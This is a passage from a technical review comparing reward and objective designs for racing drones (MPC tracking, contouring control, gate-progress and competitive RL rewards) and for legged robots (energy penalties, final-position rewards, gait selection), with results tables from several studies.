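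where $N$ is the number of steps in the controller's short plan and each term is a weighted sum of squares.

Contouring control keeps the planned line but drops its timetable. It minimises

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \Big( \|e_k\|_Q^2 + \|\omega_k\|_R^2 \Big) - \rho\,\theta_N ,$$

where $e_k$ is the deviation from the path, $\omega_k$ is the drone's rotation rate and $\theta_N$ is the distance covered along the path by the end of the plan. The weight $\rho$ determines how much deviation the controller accepts in return for progress. The path doesn't have to be one the drone could fly exactly, so *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) computes it quickly by treating the drone as a point mass. *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021), which applies the method to cars, notes that this criterion does not directly encode lap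 time. A time-optimal criterion might need less tuning, but would be much harder to solve while the car is moving.

Gate progress uses no path at all. With $p_k$ for the drone's position and $g_k$ for the centre of the next gate, the reward at each step is

$$r(k) = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\| .$$

The drone also gains 10 points for finishing and loses 10 for colliding. This reward doesn't suit the solvers MPC uses, so Song and colleagues optimised it with RL.

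Suppose a drone is flying at 20 m/s exactly along the planned line, but 0.1 seconds late. Trajectory tracking penalises it for being 2 m behind its reference point, much as it would if the drone were 2 m off to one side. Contouring control measures no deviation from the path and rewards further progress from the drone's current position. With a gate-progress reward, the delay doesn't affect later rewards, which depend only on how quickly the drone approaches the gate from where it is now.

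Gate progress isn't the same as lap time, though. The rewards for approaching a gate add up to the total reduction in distance, so a gate 10 m away is worth about 10 points at any speed. A faster drone earns more because it reaches more gates before the training episode ends, and because discounting favours earlier points. A drone that passes 0.3 m from the centre of a gate also earns 0.3 points less there, even if that line is faster.

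### Lap times and crashes

Song and colleagues designed all three controllers using a simple "nominal" model of the drone. They tested the controllers on that model with random changes to thrust and drag, on a more realistic aerodynamic model, and on a real drone. Each simulated test used 50 random starting positions and a 40 ms delay. The track has seven gates, two of them stacked.

| Test | Trajectory tracking (MPC) | Contouring control (MPC) | Gate progress (RL) |
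|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.14 s, 100% success |
| Realistic model | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.26 s, 100% success |
| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method on the model used to plan the trajectory, counting only the runs it finished. A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust, which leaves none to correct errors, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch when tracking one. The gate-progress policy was about 4% slower on the planning model but completed every simulated run.

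Engineers can make the other two methods reliable by slowing them down. In earlier work, a tracking controller always finished when its plan used less than the drone's full thrust, with a lap time of 6.12 s. A contouring controller that an expert had tuned at the track averaged 5.8 s. The gate-progress policy's real advantage is therefore closer to an 8% to 13% shorter lap time than to the gap between 85% and 0% in the table. The policy also still crashed in some of its real flights.

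An RL policy flew a more powerful drone, whose maximum thrust was 12 times its weight, for 15 laps without a crash and reached 108 km/h. On another track it beat three professional pilots after ten minutes of training in simulation. Unlike the pilots, it had almost perfect position data from a motion-capture system, and it could react with less delay.

### Changing the optimiser and changing the criterion

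RL might have won because it is a better optimiser than MPC, or because it optimised a better criterion. To compare the two as optimisers, Song and colleagues trained an RL policy to follow the time-optimal trajectory, using the same quadratic cost and weights as the MPC controller. RL tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC on both the nominal and the realistic simulated models. Both controllers flew the lap in about 4.9 s on the nominal model and failed on the realistic one.

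To test the criterion, the researchers used the same RL algorithm to train one policy on trajectory tracking and another on gate progress. They left out domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training, so that it couldn't explain any difference between the policies. Both policies flew well on the nominal model. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept a low lap time.

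The failure persisted with a different optimiser but disappeared when the criterion changed. Song and colleagues conclude that RL outperforms optimal control because "it optimizes a better objective". The two tests support this well, but neither included an MPC controller that optimised gate progress, so they can't show how MPC would have performed with the better criterion.

It is less obvious why gate progress is the better criterion, since it is only a rough stand-in for lap time, while the time-optimal trajectory exactly solves the true objective for a slightly wrong model. But gate progress includes the positions of the gates and a penalty for hitting them, which the tracking cost leaves out. RL also adds random variation to the commands during training, so a policy that flies too close to a gate's frame will sometimes hit it. At 20 m/s, saving 0.01 s is worth about 0.2 points of progress.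 An extra 2% risk of a 10-point collision penalty cancels that gain, before counting the rewards the drone misses after a crash. This probably helps explain why the gate-progress policy left more room at the gates.

Maps of the value function show the same difference. In simulation, Song and colleagues moved a drone approaching the third gate to different positions and plotted each controller's expected performance from there. For trajectory tracking, the value is highest at the reference state and falls with distance from it, regardless of where the gate is. For gate progress, the value is high along safe approaches and low near the gate's frame. A tracking controller that has drifted off course therefore heads back towards its reference, even if it cuts a corner and hits the gate, while the gate-progress policy heads for the opening from wherever it is.

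A controller that follows a path can also take account of the gates. *MPCC++* (2024) extends contouring control with safety constraints to prevent gate collisions, a learned correction to the drone's model, and automatic parameter tuning. Its lap times were on par with those of the best RL policy, and all its real-world flights succeeded. Dropping the path is one way to make a racing drone fast and robust, but a path-following controller with these additions can apparently do as well.

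### Rewarding the winner

Gate progress still prescribes part of the behaviour, because it rewards the drone for getting closer to the next gate in a straight line. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, replaced it with rewards for beating an opponent. They trained two simulated drones against each other, using a model of a 32 g quadrotor, with these rewards:

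| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | 50 |
| Crash that ends the flight | −2 |
| Other contact | −0.1 |
| Commanded rotation | $-0.15(\omega_{\text{roll}}^2 + \omega_{\text{pitch}}^2) - 0.05\,\omega_{\text{yaw}}^2$ |

The rotation term is meant to save energy, but it measures only rotation rates. (The published formulas contain an extra minus sign, which would reward the drone for spinning.) A drone also earns points for every gate it passes, even if it is losing. On a lap with six gate passes, a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points before penalties, and its opponent earns 30. The reward is much sparser than a gate-progress reward and has no term for speed, overtaking or blocking, but some shaping remains.

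Pasumarti and colleagues used a figure-of-eight track and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. Before any racing, they tested policies trained alone, giving each policy 50 attempts at three laps:

| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward, no opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% success, 4.76 s per lap | 100% success, 5.29 s per lap |
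| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% success | 98% success, 5.72 s per lap |
| Complex | 98% success, 5.68 s per lap | 94% success, 6.42 s per lap |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% success | 0% success |

The progress reward worked better on the open tracks. With no opponent, a drone presumably always counts as leading, so the sparse reward gives it the same points for a slow lap as for a fast one. Flying faster then helps only because the points come sooner, and so are discounted less, and because more laps fit into an episode.

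On the obstacle tracks, the progress reward has the same weakness as the distance criterion that trapped the robot in the U-shaped wall. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward's penalty for moving away from the gate. But the drone regains the lost reward when it returns, minus a small loss from discounting, much as in potential-based shaping. Going round the obstacle may therefore still be the best policy under this reward. Finding that policy in training is probably the harder problem, because the drone has to lose reward before it discovers that the detour leads to a higher total.

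A designer could also plan a rough path around the obstacles and reward progress along it. Pasumarti and colleagues accept that this could work for fixed obstacles, but point out that it would fail if the obstacles moved. The two scores of 0% are therefore strong evidence against rewarding straight-line progress on these tracks, but weaker evidence against dense rewards in general.

Training with the sparse reward and an opponent produced a policy that could handle both obstacle tracks. It won an average of 91.17% of its simulated races against three rival policies on four track layouts. Against the progress policy, it won all 50 races on the open figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. The average somewhat overstates its racing ability, because in five of the 12 pairings the rival couldn't reliably complete three laps. If the competitive policy won every race in those five,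 it won about 85% of the others. Its lowest win rate was 62%, against the sparse policy trained alone on the open figure of eight. It often lost those races because the drones collided or the rival behaved erratically.

Competition makes the sparse reward more informative. A lap fast enough to lead early in training may only be fast enough for second place once the opponent improves, so a drone has to keep getting faster. Pasumarti and colleagues also trained a policy against an opponent using the progress reward plus a reward for overtaking. That policy often lost more races than the plain progress policy and still failed when there were obstacles, so adding an opponent isn't enough on its own.

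### Blocking and slowing down

On the complex track, the competitive policy reached 9.9 m/s against an active opponent and averaged 5.9 m/s. After the opponent crashed, its top speed fell to 8.7 m/s and its average to 5.3 m/s, and it passed the final gate at 5.4 m/s instead of 8.3 m/s. The slowdown makes sense under the reward, because a drone with no rival left will earn first-place points at any speed unless it crashes.

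The policy also learned to block opponents. In one real race, a drone with a narrow lead flew wide as it entered a gate, forcing its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the gate's frame. The reward had no terms for blocking or slowing down. Some walking robots similarly discover gaits that nobody prescribed.

The slowing is desirable if the true objective is to win the race, but not if it is to set a lap record. The competitive reward is a good proxy for winning, but it becomes a poor proxy for minimum time as soon as the opponent drops out. Organisers might also dislike the blocking, since the reward has no penalty for causing another drone to crash.

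There is less evidence from real flights, with three races per pairing. The competitive policy was the only one to complete the figure of eight with obstacles. Without obstacles, its average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 m/s, against 0.76 m/s for the progress policy, and it crashed less often. It also beat the progress policy in their races. Across all opponents, however, the two had the same average win rate, because the competitive policy drew all three of its races against the policy trained with progress and overtaking rewards. That rival flew badly on the real track, and its unfamiliar behaviour led the competitive policy to crash twice while clearly ahead, which suggests that training against one opponent can leave a policy vulnerable to a worse one.

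### How fair were the comparisons?

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons between RL and classical controllers often favour RL in three ways. RL optimises a stated objective, while an engineer tunes the classical controller by hand. RL often trains on the test task, while the classical controller keeps settings that suit hovering. RL may also receive the upcoming reference trajectory, while researchers leave out the classical controller's feedforward terms, which use the same information.

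They tested this on simulated quadrotors that had to track smooth curves. The classical method was geometric control, a feedback law with eight adjustable gains in their version. An automatic tuner set these gains using the same reward that RL optimised. For a quadrotor with a fixed arm, the averages over 1,000 trials were:

| Controller | Reward (maximum 15) | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 13.62 | 0.118 m |
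| Geometric, with equal access | 13.79 | 0.136 m |
| Geometric, tuned for hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 m |
| Geometric, tuned by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 m |
| Geometric, without feedforward | 11.94 | 0.318 m |

Without the feedforward terms, geometric control had 2.7 times the position error of RL. With equal access to feedforward information, geometric control was only slightly less accurate than RL and earned a slightly higher reward. On an ordinary quadrotor, RL still earned a slightly higher reward, 14.20 against 13.45.

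RL's remaining advantage was that it corrected large errors quickly, while geometric control was more accurate once the drone had settled. The difference matters in fast tasks. When the quadrotor with the arm had about 1.1 seconds to reach and catch a ball, RL caught it 100% of the time and geometric control 37%. With two seconds, RL caught it 99% of the time and geometric control 97%.

Kunapuli and colleagues didn't test MPC or racing, so their figures can't be used to correct Song and colleagues' lap times. Their objection still applies to the lap-time comparison. RL had the gate positions and a collision penalty, and its training simulated the drone's delay and varied its thrust and drag, whereas the tracking controller had a reference and the nominal model. *MPCC++* suggests the difference mattered, because contouring control matched RL's lap times once it had safety constraints, a better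 model and automatic tuning.

The objection is much weaker against the two controlled tests. In one, RL and MPC optimised the same tracking cost, with the same reference and weights, and MPC tracked better. The other compared RL on two different criteria, so there was no classical controller to disadvantage. The gate-progress policy had more information about the task, but that information was part of the criterion being tested.

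One of Kunapuli and colleagues' own results supports the conclusion about criteria. They trained an RL tracking policy on simple dynamics and tested it with realistic motor delays and limits. Its position error was 0.86 m, compared with 0.23 m for a geometric controller tuned on the same simple dynamics. Using RL alone does not make a controller robust to model mismatch, so something else must explain the gate-progress policy's robustness.

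Pasumarti and colleagues compared RL policies with one another in the same simulator. Their races still had unequal training data, because the competitive policy had trained with an opponent and the two policies trained alone had not. The policy with progress and overtaking rewards had also trained with an opponent and still did poorly, which partly answers this concern. The concern doesn't apply to the tests of lone drones on obstacle tracks.

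### Keeping MPC but learning its cost

Designers can also keep MPC's short plans and command limits while letting RL choose what MPC optimises. In an early version by Song and Scaramuzza, a learned policy selects decision variables that are hard for MPC to optimise, and MPC then computes the commands. The system flew a real quadrotor through fast-moving gates.

Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, let a neural network write the whole cost. At each step, the network receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates. It outputs the weights $Q_k$ and $p_k$ in

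$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \big( z_k^{\top} Q_k z_k + p_k^{\top} z_k \big),$$

where $z_k$ lists the state and the command together. MPC then minimises this cost. During training, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the resulting command, then adjusts the network to earn more reward for gate progress. The cost is always quadratic, which keeps the MPC problem manageable, but its weights can change as soon as the drone passes a gate. Nobody has to supply a path.

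The learned cost appears to carry information about what happens after the plan ends. In a simpler hovering task, Romero and colleagues accurately predicted the cost's weights from the slope and curvature of the learned value function. This fits the theory that the ideal terminal cost for a short plan is the optimal cost-to-go.

On the same track that Song and colleagues used, the learned-cost controller was about as fast as ordinary RL. The real drone averaged 5.40 s with the learned-cost controller and 5.39 s with RL, with success rates of 87.5% and 85.7%. The difference was much larger in conditions that neither was trained on. In a simulated vertical flight with a gust 1.5 times as strong as the drone's weight, the learned-cost controller succeeded in 83% of runs, ordinary RL in 6.5% and a tracking MPC controller in none. Without the gust, the tracking controller was the most reliable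 of the three, succeeding in 72% of runs compared with 64% for the learned-cost controller, but it flew at less than half the speed.

Robustness required much more computation. Training took 11.5 hours, against 21 minutes for ordinary RL, and each command took 13.5 ms to compute instead of 0.5 ms. In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) removed most of this extra computing time by rewriting the solver for a graphics processor. Their version trained in about 27 minutes, against 16 minutes for ordinary RL on the same computer, and computed each command in 1.3 ms.

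The faster solver also let Buo and colleagues try longer plans. Simulated laps took 5.26 s or 5.10 s with a two-step plan, depending on how long the solver ran, and 4.98 s with a five-step plan, compared with 5.32 s for ordinary RL. With a ten-step plan, training failed to converge because the network had to produce too many mutually consistent weights. They had to reconstruct the track from published descriptions, so their lap times aren't comparable with the earlier ones. They haven't yet tested the controller on a real drone.

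In *Strategizing at Speed*, Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) kept both the path and a hand-written cost. They started from contouring control and added a term that rewards a drone for progressing faster than its opponent. Their game planner looks for a pair of plans in which each is the best response to the other. When the simulator paused while the drones computed, this planner won every race against a contouring controller that assumed its opponent would keep a constant velocity.

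When planning time counted and the top speed was 3 m/s, the game planner lost its advantage. It usually needed about 60 ms to compute a plan but sometimes took more than two seconds, and the drone drifted off the track. Papuc and colleagues then trained a neural network with the same cost function to produce similar plans in 3.5 ms. The network beat both the game planner and the contouring controllers in simulation, and the real races, eight per pairing, followed the same pattern.

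Here the criterion stayed the same and the better optimiser won, the reverse of what Song and colleagues found. The network beat the game planner even when the simulator paused for both, so it seems to have found better plans as well as finding them faster. However, the 3 m/s limit is about a third of the top speed that Pasumarti and colleagues' policy reached, so these races don't show whether a hand-written racing cost can compete with sparse rewards at full speed.

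## What happens when a legged robot no longer has to keep a set gait or speed?

Designers of walking robots have traditionally fixed the gait (the order in which the feet touch the ground) and the speed of the body in advance. Both are proxies for what the robot's user wants. A company that sends a four-legged robot to inspect a plant wants it to reach each gauge without falling over or running out of battery, and doesn't care about the order of its steps.

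### Why walking robots have set gaits and speeds

A leg can push against the ground only while its foot is touching it, so a planner that chooses the gait must decide which feet are down at every moment. Four feet give 16 combinations at each step, and a ten-step plan has about a trillion possible sequences. If an engineer fixes the sequence beforehand, the planner only has to find the forces, a much smoother problem that MPC can solve while the robot walks. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, note that optimising the gait sequence still often takes heavy computation or happens offline, and that methods which select a gait on the move usually consider only a few candidates.

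The usual candidate gaits come from animals. A walking animal moves one foot at a time. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a bound, the front pair of legs alternates with the hind pair, and in a pronk all four feet leave the ground at once.

Speed commands exist because separate modules plan the robot's path and control its legs. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) describe this division in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*: a planner draws a path, a path follower turns it into speed commands, and the leg controller tries to match them. A person with a joystick sends the same kind of command, so one leg controller can work with either a person or a path follower.

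RL needs no footfall schedule, but a speed reward favours some gaits over others. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, use a common form of it,

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v - v_{\text{cmd}}\|^2}{0.25}\right),$$

where $v$ is the body's horizontal velocity and $v_{\text{cmd}}$ the commanded one. Suppose the command is 1 m/s and the robot alternates between 0.7 and 1.3 m/s. It covers the same ground in the same time as a robot moving at a steady 1 m/s, but it collects only 70% of the reward.

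Rudin and colleagues consider rewards for tracking a set speed heavily biased towards trotting, because a trotting robot can keep its body at an almost constant speed. These rewards also encourage many tiny steps, which disturb the body least. To correct this side effect, designers often add a second proxy, a reward for keeping each foot in the air longer.

### An energy penalty in place of a gait

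Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, dropped the gait but kept the speed. They trained policies for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, with the reward

$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^{\top}\dot q + 20\,v^* .$$

Here $v_x$ is the forward speed, $v^*$ the target speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\omega$ the turning rate. The product $\tau^{\top}\dot q$ is the net mechanical power of the motors, and the last term is a bonus for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen.

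A robot that stands still gets a reward of exactly zero, because the bonus cancels the speed penalty. A speed error of 0.1 m/s lowers the reward by 2 points, as much as 50 W of mechanical power does. The reward therefore depends mainly on matching the target speed, and the energy term mostly affects which way of moving at that speed scores best.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, and each policy settled on a different gait. The slow one walked, the middle one trotted, and the fast one bounced, landing on all four feet at about the same time and spending roughly half of each cycle in the air. The real robot used the same footfall patterns. They compared the energy per metre in simulation with that of an MPC controller:

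| Target speed | Gait | Learned policy | MPC | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

Both controllers used the same gait at each speed, so these savings must have come from how the legs moved within the gait, not from letting the robot choose its gait. The MPC controller was an easy baseline to beat on energy use because it did not minimise energy and it swung each leg along a preset path.

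Fu and colleagues got better evidence about gaits from a different test, in which they made the MPC controller walk, trot and bounce over a range of speeds. Each gait was energy-efficient only in part of the range. At all three target speeds, the learned policy used the gait that took the least energy under MPC. An energy penalty can therefore replace a gait rule, at least in simulation. However, they estimated only mechanical energy and did not measure battery use on the real robot.

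Policies trained without the energy penalty tapped their feet rapidly, but the penalty was not enough on its own. All ten runs that used it on perfectly flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits. Training on slightly bumpy ground fixed this and made the robot lift its feet, which designers otherwise tend to encourage with a separate reward.

When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds with the same reward, it only walked and trotted, and it kept trotting at high speeds where trotting wastes energy. They attributed this to the difficulty of the optimisation, so they had the all-speed policy imitate the three single-speed policies at first and faded out the imitation over the first 2,500 rounds of training. After another 2,500 rounds on the reward alone, the policy changed gait smoothly as the speed changed. The reward had evidently allowed for all three gaits, but training without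 imitation had failed to find one of them.

### Scoring only the final position

Rudin and colleagues dropped the speed command as well. They gave ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, a target between 1 and 5 m away and a time limit, and scored only where it was at the end:

$$r_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T_r}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1 + \|x - x^*\|^2} & \text{if } t > T - T_r \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

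The robot's position is $x$ and the target is $x^*$. An episode lasts $T = 6$ seconds and only the last $T_r = 1$ second is scored, so for the first five seconds the robot may take any route at any speed with any gait.

Rewarding final position instead of speed changes how the secondary penalties work. Rudin and colleagues penalised torque, collisions, joint and foot acceleration, and abrupt commands. A robot rewarded for its speed loses reward as soon as it slows down to protect its motors, whereas one rewarded for its final position can reduce these penalties as much as possible without losing that reward, provided it still arrives on time.

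They compared this reward with speed tracking and with continuous position tracking, which applies the same position formula throughout the episode. The table gives the hardest terrain of each type that a policy trained on it could cross in simulation with 95% success.

| Terrain | Speed tracking | Continuous position | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
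| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The scoring rules were lenient towards speed tracking, which passed even if the robot crashed after covering 4 m. But the obstacle test put it at a disadvantage, because the robot received a constant command to go forward at 1 m/s, whereas in normal use a planner would have steered it round the obstacle. The obstacle row therefore reflects the missing planner as well as the reward.

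The gap and the pit are fairer comparisons because the robot has to speed up sharply and slow down to cross a wide gap, and a reward for keeping a set speed penalises both. To climb out of the pit, the robot put its front feet on the edge and pushed up with its back knees, a movement that no ordinary footfall schedule would include.

Even so, a robot rewarded for tracking speed can jump more than 0.15 m. Bellegarda and Ijspeert rewarded their smaller robot mainly for speed tracking, and it galloped over 0.8 m gaps in simulation and crossed a real 0.7 m gap. They also made it practise bounding and galloping, so it had already learned the leaping motions that a speed reward discourages. The speed reward seems to make jumping hard to discover, but not impossible.

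On flat ground, the robot running the final-position policy used a three-beat gait and moved diagonally, with one corner of its body leading. Rudin and colleagues could still control its speed by keeping the target 3 m ahead and changing the remaining time given to the policy. At low speeds, this policy needed less squared torque per metre than the speed-tracking policy, both in simulation and on the real robot, but the difference disappeared at high speeds.

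### Why continuous position tracking makes a robot rush

Continuous position tracking uses the same target and almost the same formula as final-position scoring, but it did worse on every terrain because it rewards the robot for every moment spent near the target. Suppose the target is 5 m away and the robot walks there at constant speed, then stops. With the reward spread over all six seconds, and ignoring penalties, a robot that arrives after two seconds scores 0.76 and one that arrives after five seconds scores 0.40. With the one-second window used in final-position scoring, both score 1.

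Under continuous scoring, the best policy is therefore to arrive as early as possible, like a cart that accelerates fully and then brakes fully. Penalties on torque and speed can restrain the robot, but a designer has to retune them for each task. Continuous scoring also penalizes detours and pauses, which helps explain why the policy trained this way never became reliable among obstacles. Rudin and colleagues did not run it on the real robot because its aggressive motions might have damaged the hardware.

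### Lunging, stalling and walking one way

If the final-position reward used too short a scoring window, the policy jumped or leaned towards the target at the last moment. The simulation then ended the episode and reset the robot, but a real robot would have crashed. A long enough window forced the robot to stop at the target in a stable position.

The policy also learned to stand still for most of the episode and then sprint, because discounting gave later penalties less weight. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step, at 50 steps a second, and the robot must arrive within five seconds. A steady walk with a penalty of 1 per step has a total penalty of 250, which discounting reduces to 92. If the robot waits four seconds and sprints in the fifth at a penalty of 17 per step, the total is 850, but the discounted total is only 90. The sprint therefore scores slightly better under discounting,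 although its undiscounted penalty is more than three times as large.

To counter this, Rudin and colleagues had to put back a minimum speed after removing the speed command. They gave the robot a penalty of 1 for every step on which it moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target.

Training was also less stable than with a speed reward. The learner has to estimate future reward, which is hard when the reward comes only at the end and only if the robot hasn't fallen. As a result, changing the random seed could ruin a run. Rudin and colleagues doubled the amount of experience per update, shortened the episodes from 20 to 6 seconds, and stopped the learner from estimating rewards beyond the end of an episode. Early in training, they also rewarded the robot for moving toward the target. They removed this dense reward once the task reward reached half its maximum, so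 that it could not distort the final behaviour.

Every policy still learned to walk in only one direction. That direction differed from one training run to the next, and a robot told to go another way turned round first instead of walking backwards or sideways. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* that a small asymmetry tends to grow during training because the policy keeps reusing what it has already learned for one direction.

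Mittal and colleagues add mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data. If an action worked well for a box in front of the robot, the learner also receives the equivalent action for a box behind it. Mirrored data can make training unstable, because the usual update divides by the current policy's probability of the action, and a lopsided policy may give the mirrored action a probability close to zero. They divide by the original action's probability instead.

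In simulated box climbing, the policy trained with mirrored data learned fastest and earned the highest reward. A direct penalty on asymmetry also made the policy more symmetrical, but it slowed learning and reduced performance. Using the policy trained with mirrored data, a real ANYmal climbed boxes in front of it and behind it in nearly the same way.

A robot trained like this is harder for a higher-level controller to direct. According to *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), which chains several such skills, each skill has to match its commanded position and heading only at the end of its allotted time. The robot might turn at any point before then, so the navigation policy had to learn how to combine targets, headings and time limits to produce the intended motion.

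In *Parkour in the wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) still reward position and heading only in the last second, and they keep the earlier fixes of penalising waiting and using mirrored data. They trained nine policies on different terrains, had one policy imitate all nine, and then continued training it with RL on a wider range of terrain. The final policy succeeded in 96% to 100% of simulated trials on the nine original terrains. On a new terrain, which involved climbing down onto stepping stones, it succeeded in 54% of trials, and in 92% after further training. A single policy trained on everything from scratch learned to cross only some of the terrains, much as Fu and colleagues' all-speed policy had found only some of the gaits.

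### Removing the gait rules from a modern controller

Kordos and colleagues tested gait rules directly. Their reward for the Unitree Go2 contains only speed tracking and a penalty on absolute mechanical power. Limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, abrupt commands and body tilt are constraints outside the reward. If the robot exceeds a limit, the training program treats the episode as having up to a 25% probability of ending there, which reduces the future reward the robot can expect. The policy receives a height map of the ground around the robot.

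The researchers then added or removed one component at a time. The gait rules in these tests governed how long each foot stayed in the air and how many feet touched the ground at once. Terrain level measures progress through a series of increasingly difficult simulated terrains.

| Controller | Cost of transport | Terrain level | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward with a foot air-time term | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |
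| Speed and limits | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.86% |
| Speed, limits and gait rules | 0.94 | 3.33 | 0.66% |
| Speed, limits and energy | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.50% |
| Speed, limits, energy and gait rules | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |
| Speed and energy, without limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |

Kordos and colleagues emphasise that their method's cost of transport is 56% lower than the conventional controller's. But the conventional reward penalises squared torque, not mechanical power, so this figure combines the effects of removing gait rules and scoring energy. In the matched pairs, which separate these effects, gait rules raised the cost of transport from 0.28 to 0.43 when the reward included energy and lowered it from 1.18 to 0.94 when it didn't. The gait rules apparently substituted in part for an energy term, and they became a handicap once the reward included one. They reduced the terrain level in both cases.

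Dropping the gait rules helps only if a better criterion replaces them. With neither gait rules nor an energy penalty, the robot bounded and used over four times as much energy as the robot with the energy penalty, which trotted. The bounding robot reached harder terrain in simulation, but on a real course with two steps and a downward ramp, it failed all five attempts, while the trotting robot succeeded in four. The bounding robot had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time. In simulation, an extra delay of 20 milliseconds raised its speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, but raised the trotting robot's only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

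The height map was essential too. A robot trained to save energy without it made little progress on rough ground and held one front leg out to feel for obstacles.

Unlike Fu and colleagues' robot, Kordos and colleagues' robot trots at every speed. Kordos and colleagues suggest that this may be because they penalise energy per second rather than per metre. But Fu and colleagues' penalty didn't divide by distance either. They got three gaits by training three policies, and lost one of the gaits when they trained a single policy for all speeds, as Kordos and colleagues do. Training a single policy is at least as likely an explanation.

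### Choosing from several gaits

If training tends to settle on one gait, a designer can first teach the robot many gaits and let it choose among them later. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya, 2025) starts with a policy that can follow any gait in a continuous range. While the robot moves, a planner samples possible commands and gait timings, predicts their results with a learned model, and favours those that track the commanded speed while using little energy. It also penalises sudden changes of gait.

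In simulation on flat ground, the cost of transport was between 0.77 and 0.92 at speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s. This was 15% to 21% lower than with the best fixed gait at each speed, which was trotting at the two lower speeds and pronking at the two higher ones, with a cost of transport between 0.98 and 1.09. The paper's headline figure of 36% matches the average saving over bounding, the least economical of the four fixed gaits. Some of the 15% to 21% saving may not come from changing gait, because the planner also adjusts the joint commands to save energy. Kotecha and colleagues did not test the planner with its gait held fixed.

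In a broader comparison, Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained one policy to use 11 gaits on slopes, stairs, gaps and rough ground. Four linked oscillators, one per leg, enforce the gait's timing, and the policy controls step length, step frequency, body height and how high the feet lift. They measured each gait on seven terrains at five levels of difficulty and four speeds.

Each gait was best for some combination of terrain, speed and criterion. Trotting kept the body steadiest in more than half of the combinations of speed and terrain, but used the least energy in only about a quarter. This fits Rudin and colleagues' explanation of why speed tracking leads to trotting, since rewarding a steady body will often lead to a trot even where another gait would use less energy.

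Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained a policy with the same reward but no links between the oscillators, so it could develop its own gait. The best of the 11 imposed gaits outperformed it in most situations. This comparison somewhat favors the imposed gaits, because it sets one policy against the best of 11. The ranking also depends on the weights in the shared training reward, which they took from earlier work. But the result agrees with the other evidence that a free choice of gait helps little if the training cannot explore the options.

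When the robot is in use, a second network chooses among the gaits while the first stays fixed. Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained three versions of the second network, one to minimise power, one to minimise body rotation and one to minimise joint acceleration, and each did best on its own criterion. To change the criterion, a designer has to retrain only this network, which takes minutes instead of hours. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained gait selection and leg control together, the policy usually ended up with a single gait.

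This seems to conflict with Kordos and colleagues' finding that gait rules do harm, but the two studies applied their rules for different lengths of time. Kordos and colleagues imposed one set of rules throughout training, and the finished policy was still bound by them. Bellegarda and Ijspeert imposed each gait long enough for the robot to learn it, then used the criterion of interest to determine when the robot should use it.

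### The proxies that remain

Few current systems leave both gait and speed free. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet*, Pal, Kolathaya and Ghosal (2026) reward a robot for matching a commanded speed, a contact schedule, a body height, a swing height and a foot placement rule. They studied energy use and found that the robot used about 17% less energy with feet of medium spring stiffness than with very stiff or very soft ones. Yet their reward penalizes torque, joint speed and joint acceleration rather than mechanical power.

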